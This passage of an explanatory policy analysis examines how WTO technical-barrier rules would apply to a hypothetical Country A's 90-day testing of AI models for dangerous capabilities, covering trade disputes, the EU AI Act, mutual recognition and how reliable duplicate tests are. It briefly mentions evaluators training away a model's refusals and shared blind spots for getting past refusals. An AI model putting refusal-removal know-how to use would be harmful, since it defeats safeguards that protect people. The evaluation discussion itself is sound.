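Ukraine also claimed that suspending the certificates was stricter than necessary. The panel agreed with Russia that non-conforming railway parts could derail trains, and it examined four alternatives that Ukraine had suggested. On appeal, the WTO Appellate Body agreed that three of them failed:

- Russia could have talked to the manufacturers about security, but nobody could know how the talks would end.
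- It could have asked inspectors from Kazakhstan or Belarus to go instead, but Ukraine hadn't shown that the Russian body had the power to delegate its inspections.
- It could have accredited non-Russian experts, but Ukraine had only pointed out that Russian rules didn't prohibit this.

The fourth alternative was to inspect the products without visiting the factory. Russian rules already allowed this if the last inspection had found no faults and customers hadn't complained. The panel rejected the idea because Ukraine hadn't proved that the suspended products met those conditions. The Appellate Body held that the panel had required too much of Ukraine. Because an alternative is a "conceptual tool" for judging the measure, a complainant only has to show that the alternative isn't merely theoretical and wouldn't obviously impose an undue burden. The regulator must then give specific evidence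 that it wouldn't work, for example because of prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

The Appellate Body therefore reversed the finding on the suspensions but lacked the facts to decide whether Russia had been too strict. It left the panel's findings on the refused applications in place because Ukraine had made no separate argument about them.

A complainant against A would look for an equivalent of the off-site inspection. An obvious candidate is to let A's testers work on the model over a secure connection while the weights stay on the developer's computers. If A already tests some models that way, it would find it very hard to call the method impracticable.

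### A declaration or an outside test

Suppose manufacturers bring 1,000 new designs to market and 2% of them, or 20, are faulty. Under a supplier's declaration of conformity, all 20 go on sale. An outside test that catches 90% of faulty designs stops 18 and lets two through. If the test never fails a sound design, the share of faulty designs on the market falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

The tests cost $5,000 per design, or $5 million in total. Whether that is worth paying depends on what a fault does:

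| Harm caused by each faulty design | Harm the tests prevent | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, mostly refunds | $180,000 | $5 million |
| $1 million, from kitchen fires | $18 million | $5 million |

The break-even point is the cost of a test divided by the chance that it catches a fault, which is $5,000 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about $278,000 of harm per faulty design. If manufacturers check their own work and fix half the faults before the outside test, that test is half as likely to catch one, and the break-even point doubles to about $556,000.

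With A's fee of $2 million per model and the same percentages, a dangerous model would have to cause about $111 million of harm to justify the test's cost. An engineered epidemic could easily cost far more. But nobody knows what share of models are dangerous or how many of those A's laboratory would catch. If it caught 30% instead of 90%, the break-even harm would be $333 million. Both figures leave out the sales developers lose during the 90 days.

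Under Article 5.1.2, a procedure is too strict if a less strict one would give A adequate confidence. How much confidence is adequate depends on the harm each failure would cause, but WTO law doesn't require A to pass a cost-benefit test. For toasters that occasionally burn the toast, a 2% fault rate may be acceptable, in which case a declaration is enough and a compulsory outside test is too strict. For a product whose failure could kill thousands of people, a 2% fault rate would be too high, so a declaration wouldn't be an equivalent alternative.

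The TBT Committee adopted guidelines on this choice in March 2024, after three years of work. ANAB (2024), a US accreditation body, describes their purpose as helping regulators choose and design assessment procedures that meet their needs with the fewest trade barriers. The guidelines add no obligations, but a government that can show it followed them will be better placed to defend its choice. According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, they also note the value of accreditation in giving regulators confidence in the bodies that do the testing. This advice is hard to apply to AI because there is no settled way to accredit evaluators. A could reasonably require less from accredited kettle laboratories than from AI evaluators whose competence nobody has formally checked.

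### Certification in the seal, tuna and palm oil disputes

The EU's ban on seal products let products from indigenous hunts and certain other hunts onto the market if an approved body certified them. When the ban took effect on 20 August 2010, the rules for certifying products had been out for three days and no body had approval to issue certificates, so products that qualified under EU law couldn't legally be sold. The panel in *EC–Seal Products* found that this breached Article 5.1.2 because the procedure could not have enabled any trade on the day it began.

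That finding has no legal force, because the Appellate Body ruled that the EU's measure wasn't a technical regulation and declared all the panel's conclusions under the TBT Agreement moot. Only the findings under GATT survived. But nobody has refuted the panel's reasoning about the missing certifiers, and a later panel could adopt it for a measure that the Agreement covers.

It would matter for A if its laboratory were small. A laboratory with four testing teams that each need 90 days per model can handle about 16 models a year. If developers submitted 24 models when the rule took effect, the last four would wait 540 days for a result. For those four, A's procedure would have much the same effect as a ban.

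The tuna dispute was about how much checking different fisheries needed. For large boats in the eastern tropical Pacific, where Mexico's fleet fished, the United States required an independent observer to confirm that the tuna was dolphin-safe. Elsewhere it accepted the captain's word, and in 2012 it didn't require captains there to say whether other fishing methods had killed dolphins. The Appellate Body found that the rules weren't "calibrated" to the risks to dolphins in different places.

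The United States rewrote the rules in 2013, but in 2015 the Appellate Body found that they still treated other fisheries with comparably high risks more leniently. In 2016 the United States added requirements for the riskier fisheries and kept the observers in Mexico's fishery, and in 2018 the Appellate Body accepted the rules. So the United States could demand much stronger proof from some suppliers than from others, as long as the differences in proof matched the differences in risk.

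These rulings came under Article 2.1, since the checks were part of the labelling regulation, but the idea fits Article 5.1.2 well. A gives every model above its computation threshold the same 90-day evaluation. Weather-forecasting models above that threshold can't explain how to culture a virus, so A would have trouble justifying why they need the same biological test as a general-purpose assistant.

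In the palm oil dispute, Malaysia challenged an EU law that classed palm oil as a crop with a high risk of causing deforestation indirectly and would phase out its contribution to renewable energy targets. A producer could avoid this by having its fuel certified as low-risk, for example because it came from higher yields or previously unused land. The panel found deficiencies in how the EU had designed and implemented the low-risk criteria, and found that the EU had failed to review its data on crops in time. Together these failures meant that the EU was administering its measure in an arbitrary or unjustifiable way.

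A could make the same mistake if it promised to exempt models with strong safeguards but never specified what developers had to show. It also needs to review its threshold regularly, just as the EU needed to review its crop data.

### The routes in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies different procedures to different high-risk systems. 고 sets out the routes as follows.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
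|---|---|
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever that law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| Biometric system whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system whose provider applies them only in part or not at all | An outside body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider itself |

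A provider that assesses itself must set up a quality management system, check its technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirm that it designed the AI system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. An outside body examines much the same things but can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and carry out regular audits.

This is a fairly light regime for software that screens job applicants, and it would be hard to challenge as too strict. The biometric route is easier to challenge, because a provider can assess itself only if it follows European standards or specifications. While these are late or missing, it has to pay an outside body to do the assessment, however well it follows an international standard. General-purpose models need no outside certificate in the EU, so A's rule is much stricter for the same products, and A will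 have to justify the difference by the risks it is testing for.

#### Retesting after updates

Unlike a kettle, an AI system may change after its provider puts it on the market, so the AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned in advance and that the original assessment covered don't count. 고 doubts that providers can predict how a continuously learning system will change. 고 argues that if the EU rarely asks for a new assessment, the old one stops giving adequate confidence, but if it asks for one after every minor update, it breaches Article 5.1.2.

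After a product changes, Article 5.2.7 of the TBT Agreement limits the government to the checks it needs for adequate confidence that the product still meets the requirements. If a developer changes the tone of a model's answers, a laboratory could rerun a small sample of the biology questions and stop if the scores haven't moved. If the developer gives the model more training on scientific papers, a full biology test makes sense, but the laboratory may have no reason to repeat the cyberattack test.

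A's rule has no provision for updates. If A treated each update as a new model, a developer that released one every month would have three newer versions by the time the laboratory finished testing the first. Customers in A would always use an old model, possibly one with security flaws that the developer had already fixed.

#### Data without errors

The AI Act requires the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. According to 고, nobody can realistically verify this for the enormous, unstructured datasets of modern models, and a requirement that developers can't meet could be stricter than adequate confidence requires. China has made a similar complaint in the TBT Committee.

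The objection is sound against a strict reading, but the quoted qualification makes it much weaker. It also fits better under Article 2.2, because data quality is a requirement of the regulation itself. Article 5.1.2 would be relevant if an assessor insisted on examining all the data when a random sample would do. If an assessor checks 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one record in 1,000 is wrong. Reading another billion records would take far more work and add little assurance.

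#### Access to the model

Outside bodies can also obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters. 고 argues that this may conflict with Article 5.2.4, which requires governments to keep information confidential in a way that protects legitimate commercial interests. AI companies find their algorithms hard to patent, and a patent application would reveal them anyway, so they depend on trade secrets. 고 adds that the parameters wouldn't help assessors much, because even with full access they couldn't work out why a model made a particular decision. Requiring access might therefore also be stricter than necessary.

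Governments can still ask for secrets, but Article 5.2.4 requires them to protect what they receive, and Article 5.2.3 limits their requests to what they need to carry out the assessment and set the fee. Under the AI Act, an assessor must exhaust all other reasonable means before requesting this kind of access, give reasons for its request, and follow EU law on trade secrets.

고's point about unexplainable parameters is strong for a credit model that turned somebody down, but weaker for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where testers don't need to explain individual answers. They want the weights so they can train away the model's refusals and find out what it can do without them. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public, and for other models the experiment shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

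### Clauses on source code

Some trade agreements go further than the TBT Agreement and restrict demands for source code, the instructions that programmers write. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), a government can't require access to another party's source code, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for selling software. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

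Each clause leaves some room for regulators. The USMCA lets a regulatory body demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. The EU-UK trade agreement confirms that its general and security exceptions apply to certification procedures.

If A had signed the USMCA, it would first argue that weights aren't source code, because nobody writes them and a list of a trillion numbers contains no instructions a programmer could read. A developer's government would reply that the weights are the most valuable part of the software and that the clause makes little sense if it protects everything except them. No tribunal has decided this. A could also rely on the exception for examinations, but the word "specific" suggests a check on a particular company for a particular reason, and A examines every model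 before sale. Requesting access only when other methods have failed, as the AI Act does, would fit the exception better.

WTO rules contain no such clause. According to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), negotiators left source code out of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which 67 members have backed, and other members have blocked the agreement from being added to WTO rules. So whether A faces a limit on demands for code depends on which regional agreements it has signed.

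### When the tests are unreliable

Article 5.1.2 limits how much testing a government may demand, on the assumption that a good enough test exists. That assumption is doubtful for AI. 고 argues that AI challenges the idea of conformity itself, because its outputs are probabilistic and even its designers don't fully understand its decisions.

Both sides in a dispute could use this. A would argue that weak tests justify more testing and deeper access, while a complainant would argue that a test that can't provide confidence shouldn't keep products off the market. The complainant's argument has a basis in the railway case, where the panel said it would not need to compare a procedure with alternatives if the procedure contributed nothing to adequate confidence.

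A has the stronger argument, at least on the principle of testing, because a high score on a capability test is more informative than a low one. If a model guides novices through a dangerous procedure, the laboratory knows that it can do so, whereas a low score may only reflect weak testing. A test that catches some dangerous models therefore contributes to adequate confidence, even if a pass proves little.

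Unreliable tests also make a developer's own statement less trustworthy. When the result depends on how hard the testers try, a developer that wants to sell its model has a reason not to try very hard. This is a reason to have an outsider examine the model, but it doesn't show that the outsider has to be a state laboratory in the importing country.

No procedure removes all risk, so "adequate" can't mean certain. A sensible reading for AI is that a government may demand the best evidence testers can currently produce at a reasonable cost, if the harm is grave enough. Under the same reading, the government would have to drop parts of the test that turn out to provide no useful evidence.

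### Country A's 90 days, laboratory and weights

A has a strong case for requiring some outside test, because the possible harm is very large and a supplier's declaration is unlikely to provide as much confidence. A's difficulties come from how it designed the procedure.

Article 5.2.1 requires governments to complete assessments as quickly as possible, and Article 5.2.2 requires them to publish the normal processing time or tell applicants how long to expect. If experiments with novices take 90 days, A can defend its 90-day period for models that need them, but it will struggle to do so for the others. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and a five-day screening test shows that only four need the full 90-day evaluation. Screening every model first would cut the average wait from 90 days to 23. A complainant would offer this as a less strict alternative, and A would have to show that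 the screening test misses dangerous models. A could also let developers submit a nearly finished model, so that much of the testing takes place before the planned release.

**The laboratory in A's territory.** Under Article 5.2.6, the location of a testing facility must not cause applicants unnecessary inconvenience. A has some good reasons to want its own laboratory, such as keeping the questions secret and supervising the staff, but those reasons concern who runs the test, not where it takes place. A's employees could take the questions to the developer's offices or work through a secure connection. Under the railway ruling, A would have to prove with specific evidence that these alternatives wouldn't work. A's refusal to look at foreign results is a separate problem under Article 6.

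Country A can probably justify tests that change a model's weights, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping a copy of them. Its testers could retrain the model on the developer's computers and take away only the results. A copy in A's laboratory would also give thieves another place to attack, and each country that followed A's example would add one more. A panel would be entitled to count this added risk against A, since the tests are meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands.

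A complainant would therefore probably win on the copied weights and on the single 90-day period for every model. It would have a good chance against the laboratory requirement if it could describe a workable remote test. The threshold is safe from challenge if A adds the capability trigger. With those changes, A could still keep dangerous models off its market and require testing by someone other than the developer.

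## Deciding whether to accept test results from abroad

A can require testing by someone other than the developer, but that tester could be abroad. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute has spent three months testing a model and written a report. Under A's rule, the laboratory in A ignores the report and starts its own 90 days of testing. Several articles of the TBT Agreement are relevant here, and some require much more than others.

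### What the Agreement requires and what it only encourages

| Article | What a Member has to do | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | Consider accepting another Member's different regulation as equivalent | Must give "positive consideration" |
| 6.1 | Accept results from procedures in other Members if satisfied that they offer equivalent assurance | Must, "whenever possible" |
| 6.2 | Design its own procedures so that it can accept foreign results | Must, as far as practicable |
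| 6.3 | Negotiate a mutual recognition agreement when another Member asks | Encouraged |
| 6.4 | Let assessment bodies in other Members take part in its procedures on equal terms | Encouraged |
| 9.1 | Help create international assessment systems and join them | Must, wherever practicable |

Article 6.1 applies even when the foreign procedure differs from the importer's own, so A can't reject a report just because the British testers used another method. But A has to accept the report only if it is "satisfied". The WTO's food safety agreement is stricter on importers, who must accept an exporter's measures as equivalent once the exporter has objectively demonstrated that they are. The TBT Agreement has no such provision. Still, a government can hardly claim to be unsatisfied by evidence it has never looked at. No panel appears to have ruled on how far this discretion goes.

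Governments may also need to consult each other first, in particular about whether the foreign laboratories are competent. Under Article 6.1.1, the importer must take accreditation into account as an indication of competence. *The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a paper by ILAC, the international network of laboratory accreditation bodies, overstates this by claiming in its heading that the Agreement recognizes ILAC's own arrangement. The article mentions accreditation only as an example and names no network. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, also overstate the role of accreditation in *AI Certification*, where they write that it ensures other WTO members can recognize a laboratory's results as equivalent to their own. Accreditation helps, but the importing government still has to be satisfied that the results are equivalent.

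A might prefer to quote the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which wants governments to avoid duplicate assessments "which are not justified on grounds of safety and public health" (*Recognition of Conformity Assessment Procedures and Results*, 2021). But even when the thing being tested is dangerous, safety justifies a second test only if it can find something the first could have missed.

### Five levels of trust

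A government needs to trust a foreign laboratory least when it reads the laboratory's report and makes its own decision. It still has to trust that the laboratory did what it reported, but it can check by asking for the raw records or repeating part of the test.

No ministry can check thousands of laboratories this way, so accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A regulator then relies on its own country's accreditor, which relies on a foreign accreditor, which has visited the laboratory. According to ILAC, the TBT Committee's 2024 guidelines note that these arrangements can support the acceptance of results worldwide. ANAB says its results are accepted in over 80 countries. But the arrangements bind only the accreditors, so a regulator can still refuse a laboratory's report.

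Certification schemes go further, because members agree in advance how to treat each other's certificates. The kettle maker can use the IECEE CB scheme, which members of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up for electrical goods. It covers more than 50 countries. One participating laboratory tests the kettle against the IEC standard and any declared national differences, such as voltage. Certifiers in the other countries then issue their own marks without repeating the tests.

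Common Criteria is a closer comparison for AI. It is a method for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. About 30 governments recognize each other's certificates under it, though they can refuse them on national security grounds. Governments used to recognize certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of depth, but since 2014 they have generally stopped at the second unless the evaluation followed a profile they had written together for that kind of product. Deeper evaluations depend more on how skilfully the testers attack the product, which makes it harder for another government to know how much to trust a pass. Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI have the same problem because their results also depend on the testers' skill.

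Under a mutual recognition agreement, a government trusts another government's supervision of laboratories. Each side designates its own laboratories and certifiers, and the other accepts their work. The exporter's product must still meet the importing country's rules.

Equivalence requires the most trust, because the importer lets in products that meet a rule different from its own. The EU and the United States have had an equivalence agreement for marine equipment since 2004. It covers items, such as life-saving and navigation equipment, for which both sides' rules implement the same international shipping conventions, so each side accepted a rule much like its own.

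### The EU–US agreement of 1998

On 20 June 1997, the United States and the European Community finished negotiating a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors. They signed it in London in May 1998. Draft US press guidance, preserved on an engineers' mailing list as *MRA US-EU*, put the two-way trade covered at more than $50 billion and said the agreement would end duplicate testing. The draft is a weak source for the figure, but it shows what the negotiators hoped for.

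Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the United States and the European Community, each side would test products against the importing side's requirements, according to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. A laboratory in Munich could therefore certify a German machine against American rules, and neither side had to change its rules or accept the other's. The agreement's preamble set much the same condition as Article 6.1 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, that recognition must offer assurance equivalent to the importing side's own procedures.

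| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Came into operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Came into operation |
| Recreational boats | Came into operation |
| Electrical safety | EU suspended it in January 2003 |
| Medical devices | Never came into operation |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled, then succeeded under a new text from 2017 |

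Radio and interference tests were good candidates for accepting foreign results because laboratories measure frequencies and power levels in agreed units, and a faulty device is usually a nuisance rather than a danger to life. The US communications regulator was also opening its certification work to private bodies at the time, so it already needed a way to approve outside certifiers.

#### Electrical safety

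Electrical safety tests are just as measurable, but the annex failed because of who was allowed to approve the laboratories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many electrical products used at work to have approval from a laboratory it has recognized. The EU expected OSHA to rely on European governments' on-site assessments of European laboratories. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the EU's governments complained that OSHA had not done so and that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognizing European bodies. They said European products had lost market access as a result and that numerous consultations had not solved the problem.

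This is one side's account. Unequal stakes also help explain why nobody in Washington pressed the issue. European law already let makers of most electrical goods declare their own products compliant, so American exporters gained little from the annex, while European exporters needed American approvals and stood to gain a lot.

The European Commission then asked OSHA to accept suppliers' declarations instead. OSHA requested public comments in October 2008 (OSHA, 2010) and refused in December 2010. Its head, David Michaels, called the existing system reliable and cost-effective, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*. So twelve years after the agreement was signed, European kettles for American office kitchens still had to be tested by an American-recognized laboratory.

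#### Medical devices and medicines

The medical device annex covered reports on factories' quality systems and, for some devices of low or medium risk, evaluations before sale. The two sides gave themselves three years to build confidence. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written with the European Commission, records that neither side was ready to list any assessment bodies when the three years ended in December 2001. They extended the period by 24 months.

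The following year, the FDA confirmed that two European bodies, SGS Yarsley and TÜV Product Service, met its criteria. It also did six joint audits with European auditors, and SGS Yarsley did two inspections alone. The annex could not start until each side had a substantial number of listed bodies, and that never happened. Checking the European auditors took more time and staff than the regulators were willing to put in, though nothing in the report suggests that the auditors were incompetent.

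The annex on medicines covered reports of factory inspections (FDA 1998), and it also stalled. It recovered after Congress gave the FDA clearer authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections. FDA staff then watched European inspectorates audit each other. A revised annex took effect in November 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognized the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries for human medicines. This took 21 years from the signing of the original agreement, but it shows that regulators can come to trust each other even when lives are at stake.

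AI evaluations resemble the medicine inspections more than the radio tests, because the potential harm is severe and the work requires judgment. A should therefore expect an agreement to require years of observing foreign testers. It should also check that its own law lets officials rely on what they observe, because a treaty is of little use if the law requires the regulator to do everything itself.

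### What recognition does to trade

Chen and Mattoo (2008) studied manufacturing trade among about 40 countries, comparing trade covered by mutual recognition agreements with trade that wasn't. The agreements raised trade between participants, generally without harming other countries. But when agreements had restrictive rules of origin, which limit them to goods made in the participating countries, participants also bought less from outsiders. Baller (2007), a World Bank working paper on telecommunications equipment and medical devices, found that partners in recognition agreements were more likely to trade at all and traded more.

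The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is harder to estimate. Governments tend to sign these agreements with countries they already trade with heavily, which can make the agreements look more effective than they are. Counting every signed agreement can make them look less effective than they are, because the count includes the medical device annex, which did not get any device across the Atlantic faster.

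Exporters seem to value saving time more than saving money. Firms surveyed in Chinese Taipei ranked saving time as the main benefit of having products assessed at home, followed by easier communication with the laboratory and then lower costs, according to the WTO's *Thematic Sessions on Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2016).

#### Five tests or one

The same is true of the AI developers affected by A's rule. Suppose five markets each require a test that costs $2 million and takes 90 days, and a developer would sell $100,000 a day in each market once allowed to enter.

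| Arrangement | Fees | Last market opens | Laboratories with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests, one after another | $10 million | Day 450 | 5 |
| Five tests at once | $10 million | Day 90 | 5 |
| One shared test | $2 million | Day 90 | 1 |

The shared test saves $8 million in fees. It also opens four of the markets 90, 180, 270 and 360 days sooner than testing one after another would. Those 900 extra days of sales are worth $90 million.

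Testing at all five laboratories at once avoids the delay but puts a copy of the model's weights in each. If each laboratory has an independent 1% chance of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 4.9%. Governments could reduce this risk by testing on the developer's computers, though the fees would remain.

### Recognizing some countries and not others

Countries usually start by recognizing test results from a few partners, but WTO law generally requires Members to treat each other equally. Under Article I of GATT, an advantage given to one country's products must go "immediately and unconditionally" to like products from every other Member. However, Article 6.3 of the TBT Agreement encourages recognition agreements between particular Members, so an agreement can't be illegal simply because it leaves others out.

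The railway dispute between Ukraine and Russia helps show where the limit lies. Russia belonged to a customs union with Belarus and Kazakhstan, whose certifiers applied the same technical regulation to railway products. Russian authorities would recognize a Belarusian certificate for a part made in any of the three countries if the applicant was registered in Belarus, but not for an identical part made in Ukraine. The panel in WTO's *Russia* (2018) found that this broke GATT's rules against favouring domestic products and against favouring some foreign products over others. Ukraine didn't need to prove that it had lost sales, because these rules protect the opportunity to compete. Its claim under Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement failed because the panel wasn't persuaded that the article covered the refusal.

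The certifier and the rules were the same in each case, so Russia could not cite doubts about competence. If country A accepted reports from the British institute after inspecting it, Brazil could reasonably demand that A examine a Brazilian laboratory on the same terms, but not that A accept reports from a laboratory it had never examined. A also could not accept the institute's report on a British model while rejecting its equally thorough report on a Brazilian one.

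Some agreements have made the mistake of covering only goods made in the parties' own territories. The EU's agreement with Australia originally did this, but the parties removed the restriction in 2013.

The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) calls for closer cooperation on AI standards with trusted partners, giving priority to those that uphold democratic values. The EU may choose whom to write standards with on political grounds, but using the same grounds to decide whose test results to accept would be harder to justify, because acceptance under Article 6.1 depends on whether the test offers equivalent assurance. A government's politics could still matter if they gave it the power to make a laboratory change its results.

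#### The US bilateral deals

From July 2025 the United States obtained a series of promises to accept American approvals, usually as part of a bargain over tariffs.

- Indonesia agreed to accept cars built to US safety and emissions standards, as well as FDA authorizations for medical devices and medicines.
- Japan agreed to accept American-made cars certified in the United States without further tests.
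- South Korea agreed to drop its cap of 50,000 on American cars that could enter on the strength of US safety standards.
- Argentina made a broader promise, to admit US goods that comply with applicable US or international standards, or US regulations, without additional conformity assessment. It signed a full agreement in February 2026.

The EU and the United States said in August 2025 that they intended to recognize each other's car standards. Most of the other commitments are made to the United States without a matching commitment in return.

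These promises amount to equivalence, the form of recognition that requires the most trust, but they came out of tariff negotiations rather than years of joint audits. That doesn't make them unlawful, since any Member may accept foreign approvals unilaterally, and a small regulator can sensibly rely on the FDA's. The legal problem is the phrase "US goods". If Argentina admits an American device because the FDA authorized it, but turns away a German-made device with the same authorization, it is discriminating by where the device was made, as in the railway case. Argentina could solve this by accepting FDA authorization wherever the device comes from. South Korea has a better defence than most because it has a full free trade agreement with the United States, and GATT has an exception for such agreements.

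*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reported that no US federal law or regulation applied to systems such as large language models. A robot running such a model could therefore comply with every applicable federal rule without anyone having tested what the model can do. If A had signed the same clause as Argentina, the United States could argue that A had given up its right to test the robot's model. A would reply that the clause covers only risks that US rules address, so there is nothing to accept where the United States has no test. A's reading is more sensible, but A would do better to write an exception for AI than to rely on that reading.

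### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the AI Act allows foreign assessment bodies to do the work of European ones if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the Act's requirements for such bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127 refers to the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement and supports recognizing competent bodies wherever they are established. It also calls for the Commission to actively pursue mutual recognition agreements.

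The recital is broader than the article, which excludes even a first-rate laboratory if its country has no agreement with the EU. A complainant could say that Article 6.1 requires the EU to accept results whenever possible, with or without a treaty. The EU would reply that Article 6.1 also provides for prior consultations and lets the importing member limit acceptance to designated bodies, and that an agreement is the normal way to arrange both. That is a good answer as long as the EU is willing to negotiate. If it refused to negotiate with a country that has competent laboratories, the requirement for an agreement would start to look like a refusal to accept their results.

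The EU already has a model in CETA, its trade agreement with Canada. CETA's clause *Incorporation of the TBT Agreement* brings in Article 6 of the TBT Agreement and preserves a separate protocol on accepting assessment results. Broadly, each side's accreditors can judge a laboratory competent to test against the other side's rules, which avoids the dispute that made the electrical safety annex fail. The protocol was written for goods such as machinery, toys and electrical equipment.

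In the meantime, a European body can subcontract work to a foreign laboratory if the provider agrees, but the European body is responsible for the result. Few developers need any of this yet, because the Act seldom requires an outside assessment.

### Can two laboratories get the same result?

The network of state AI institutes has run joint tests to see how well its members' methods agree. In the first, published in November 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in method, such as how testers set up the model and worded the prompts, could change the scores. In a second exercise in early 2025, which covered ten languages, automated and human graders sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe. In July 2025 the institutes reported on tests of AI agents, which take actions with software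 tools. These results also depended on settings such as how many attempts the agent had and how random its outputs were.

These conditions made agreement easier, because the institutes wanted to agree and, in the first two exercises, used models that anyone could download. Results would probably differ more between laboratories that kept their questions secret and tested for something as hard to measure as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

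A can cite this variation in scores between runs as a reason not to be satisfied with foreign results. But A's own laboratory has the same problem, and under Article 6.1 the benchmark for the foreign procedure is the importer's own. If A's scores would also move by several points on a rerun, A can't demand perfect reproducibility from tests done in London.

Kuch and Kirmes think that the general framework for certifying AI already exists in the ISO/IEC 17000 series of standards on how to test, inspect and certify. They find that it still lacks agreed quantities to measure, thresholds for them, and test methods that give comparable results. Until these exist, they call the certification of a developer's management system the only "trust anchor" for complex models. Relying on that certification is reasonable for a company's hiring software, where managers can watch how people use it and correct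 mistakes, but it is of little use to A, which needs to know what the model can do.

They also suggest synthetic reference datasets against which laboratories could check their methods. The equivalent for dangerous capabilities would be a set of models that the organizers had trained to have known dangerous capabilities. A could send ten such models to a foreign laboratory and see how many it identifies as dangerous. A laboratory that misses dangers 20% of the time would have a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of finding all ten, so the exercise would usually reveal the problem. With 20 models, the chance of finding them all falls to about 1%. A should put its own laboratory through the same exercise, since it has to show what assurance its own procedure offers.

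#### Evaluators who work for the companies

A developer might also send A a report from an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research. Article 6.1 probably doesn't oblige A to accept it. The article covers the results of conformity assessment procedures, which check a product against a regulation or standard, whereas these evaluators work to terms they have agreed with the developer. But A could commission such a team to run A's own test at the developer's offices. If the developer is allowed to remove confidential passages from the report, the contract should let A's officials read them, because a redaction could hide the result A wants.

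### What a second test adds

A single test is better on fees and delays, but that calculation leaves out the chance that the test is wrong. Suppose each test misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If five laboratories test the model and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or 0.032%. If the five countries share one test, the chance that they all miss it is 20%, which is 625 times as high.

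Real laboratories are unlikely to be independent. They read the same papers, use the same software and may all fail to think of the same trick for getting past a model's refusals. Suppose that in 10% of cases such a shared blind spot defeats every laboratory, and that other errors are independent. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 20%, each laboratory must miss about 11% of the remaining cases. The chance that all five miss the danger is then

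0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111^5 ≈ 10.0%.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared blind spot, and hiring a sixth laboratory that works the same way would not reduce it. If the blind spot affects only 2% of cases, the remaining risk is about 2%.

More tests also produce more false alarms. The table assumes independent errors and a 5% chance that each test wrongly fails a safe model.

| Independent tests | Fees | All miss the danger | At least one fails a safe model |
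|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | $4 million | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | $6 million | 0.8% | 14% |
| 5 | $10 million | 0.032% | 23% |

The second test prevents 16 of every 20 misses, and the third, fourth and fifth together can prevent only the other four. Two tests by different methods are therefore a better use of money than five similar ones.

Duplicate tests also protect people only if governments tell each other what they find. If five countries test a model and each acts only on its own result, each still admits a dangerous model 20% of the time. The 0.032% figure applies only if all five countries act when one laboratory finds the danger. A country that refuses foreign results on safety grounds also rejects foreign laboratories' warnings about dangerous models.

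### Country A's refusal

A's rule ignores test results from all foreign countries. Because it treats those countries alike, it avoids the problem that Russia had, but it still has a problem under Article 6.

A complainant would probably start with Article 6.2, which requires A's procedure, as far as practicable, to allow foreign results to be accepted. A's rule provides no way to submit them, which the complainant can show from the rule's text. A claim under Article 6.1 would be harder, because the complainant would have to identify a foreign evaluation, such as the British institute's, and show that it offers assurance equivalent to A's. That may be difficult if the foreign testers had only a week with the model or never tested it with its refusals removed. A would have to review such a report before rejecting it, but would then have a sound reason to do so.

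Secrecy is a better reason for caution. A foreign institute may have promised the developer not to share its findings, or may not want to reveal its test questions about pathogens. A doesn't have to accept a result that it can't examine. It could ask the developer to consent to disclosure, or send an official to read the records at the institute.

A's other good argument is that a second, independent test catches dangers that the first one missed. This justifies requiring a second test but not refusing all foreign results, because A could require two passes by different methods and let a foreign laboratory supply one of them. A complainant might object that Article 6.1 would then require A to accept two foreign passes. The complainant would be right if both offered the assurance A wants. A could reply that its own secret questions make the second test independent, since no developer could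 have trained a model on them.

A should publish what it expects from a foreign evaluation, including how long the testers work, what access they have and what records they keep. It can then accept results from laboratories in any country that find the planted capabilities, and repeat a sample of their work from time to time. If a foreign laboratory reports that a model is dangerous, A can suspend the model immediately and check the finding with its own test.

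## Notifying the draft and answering other governments' concerns

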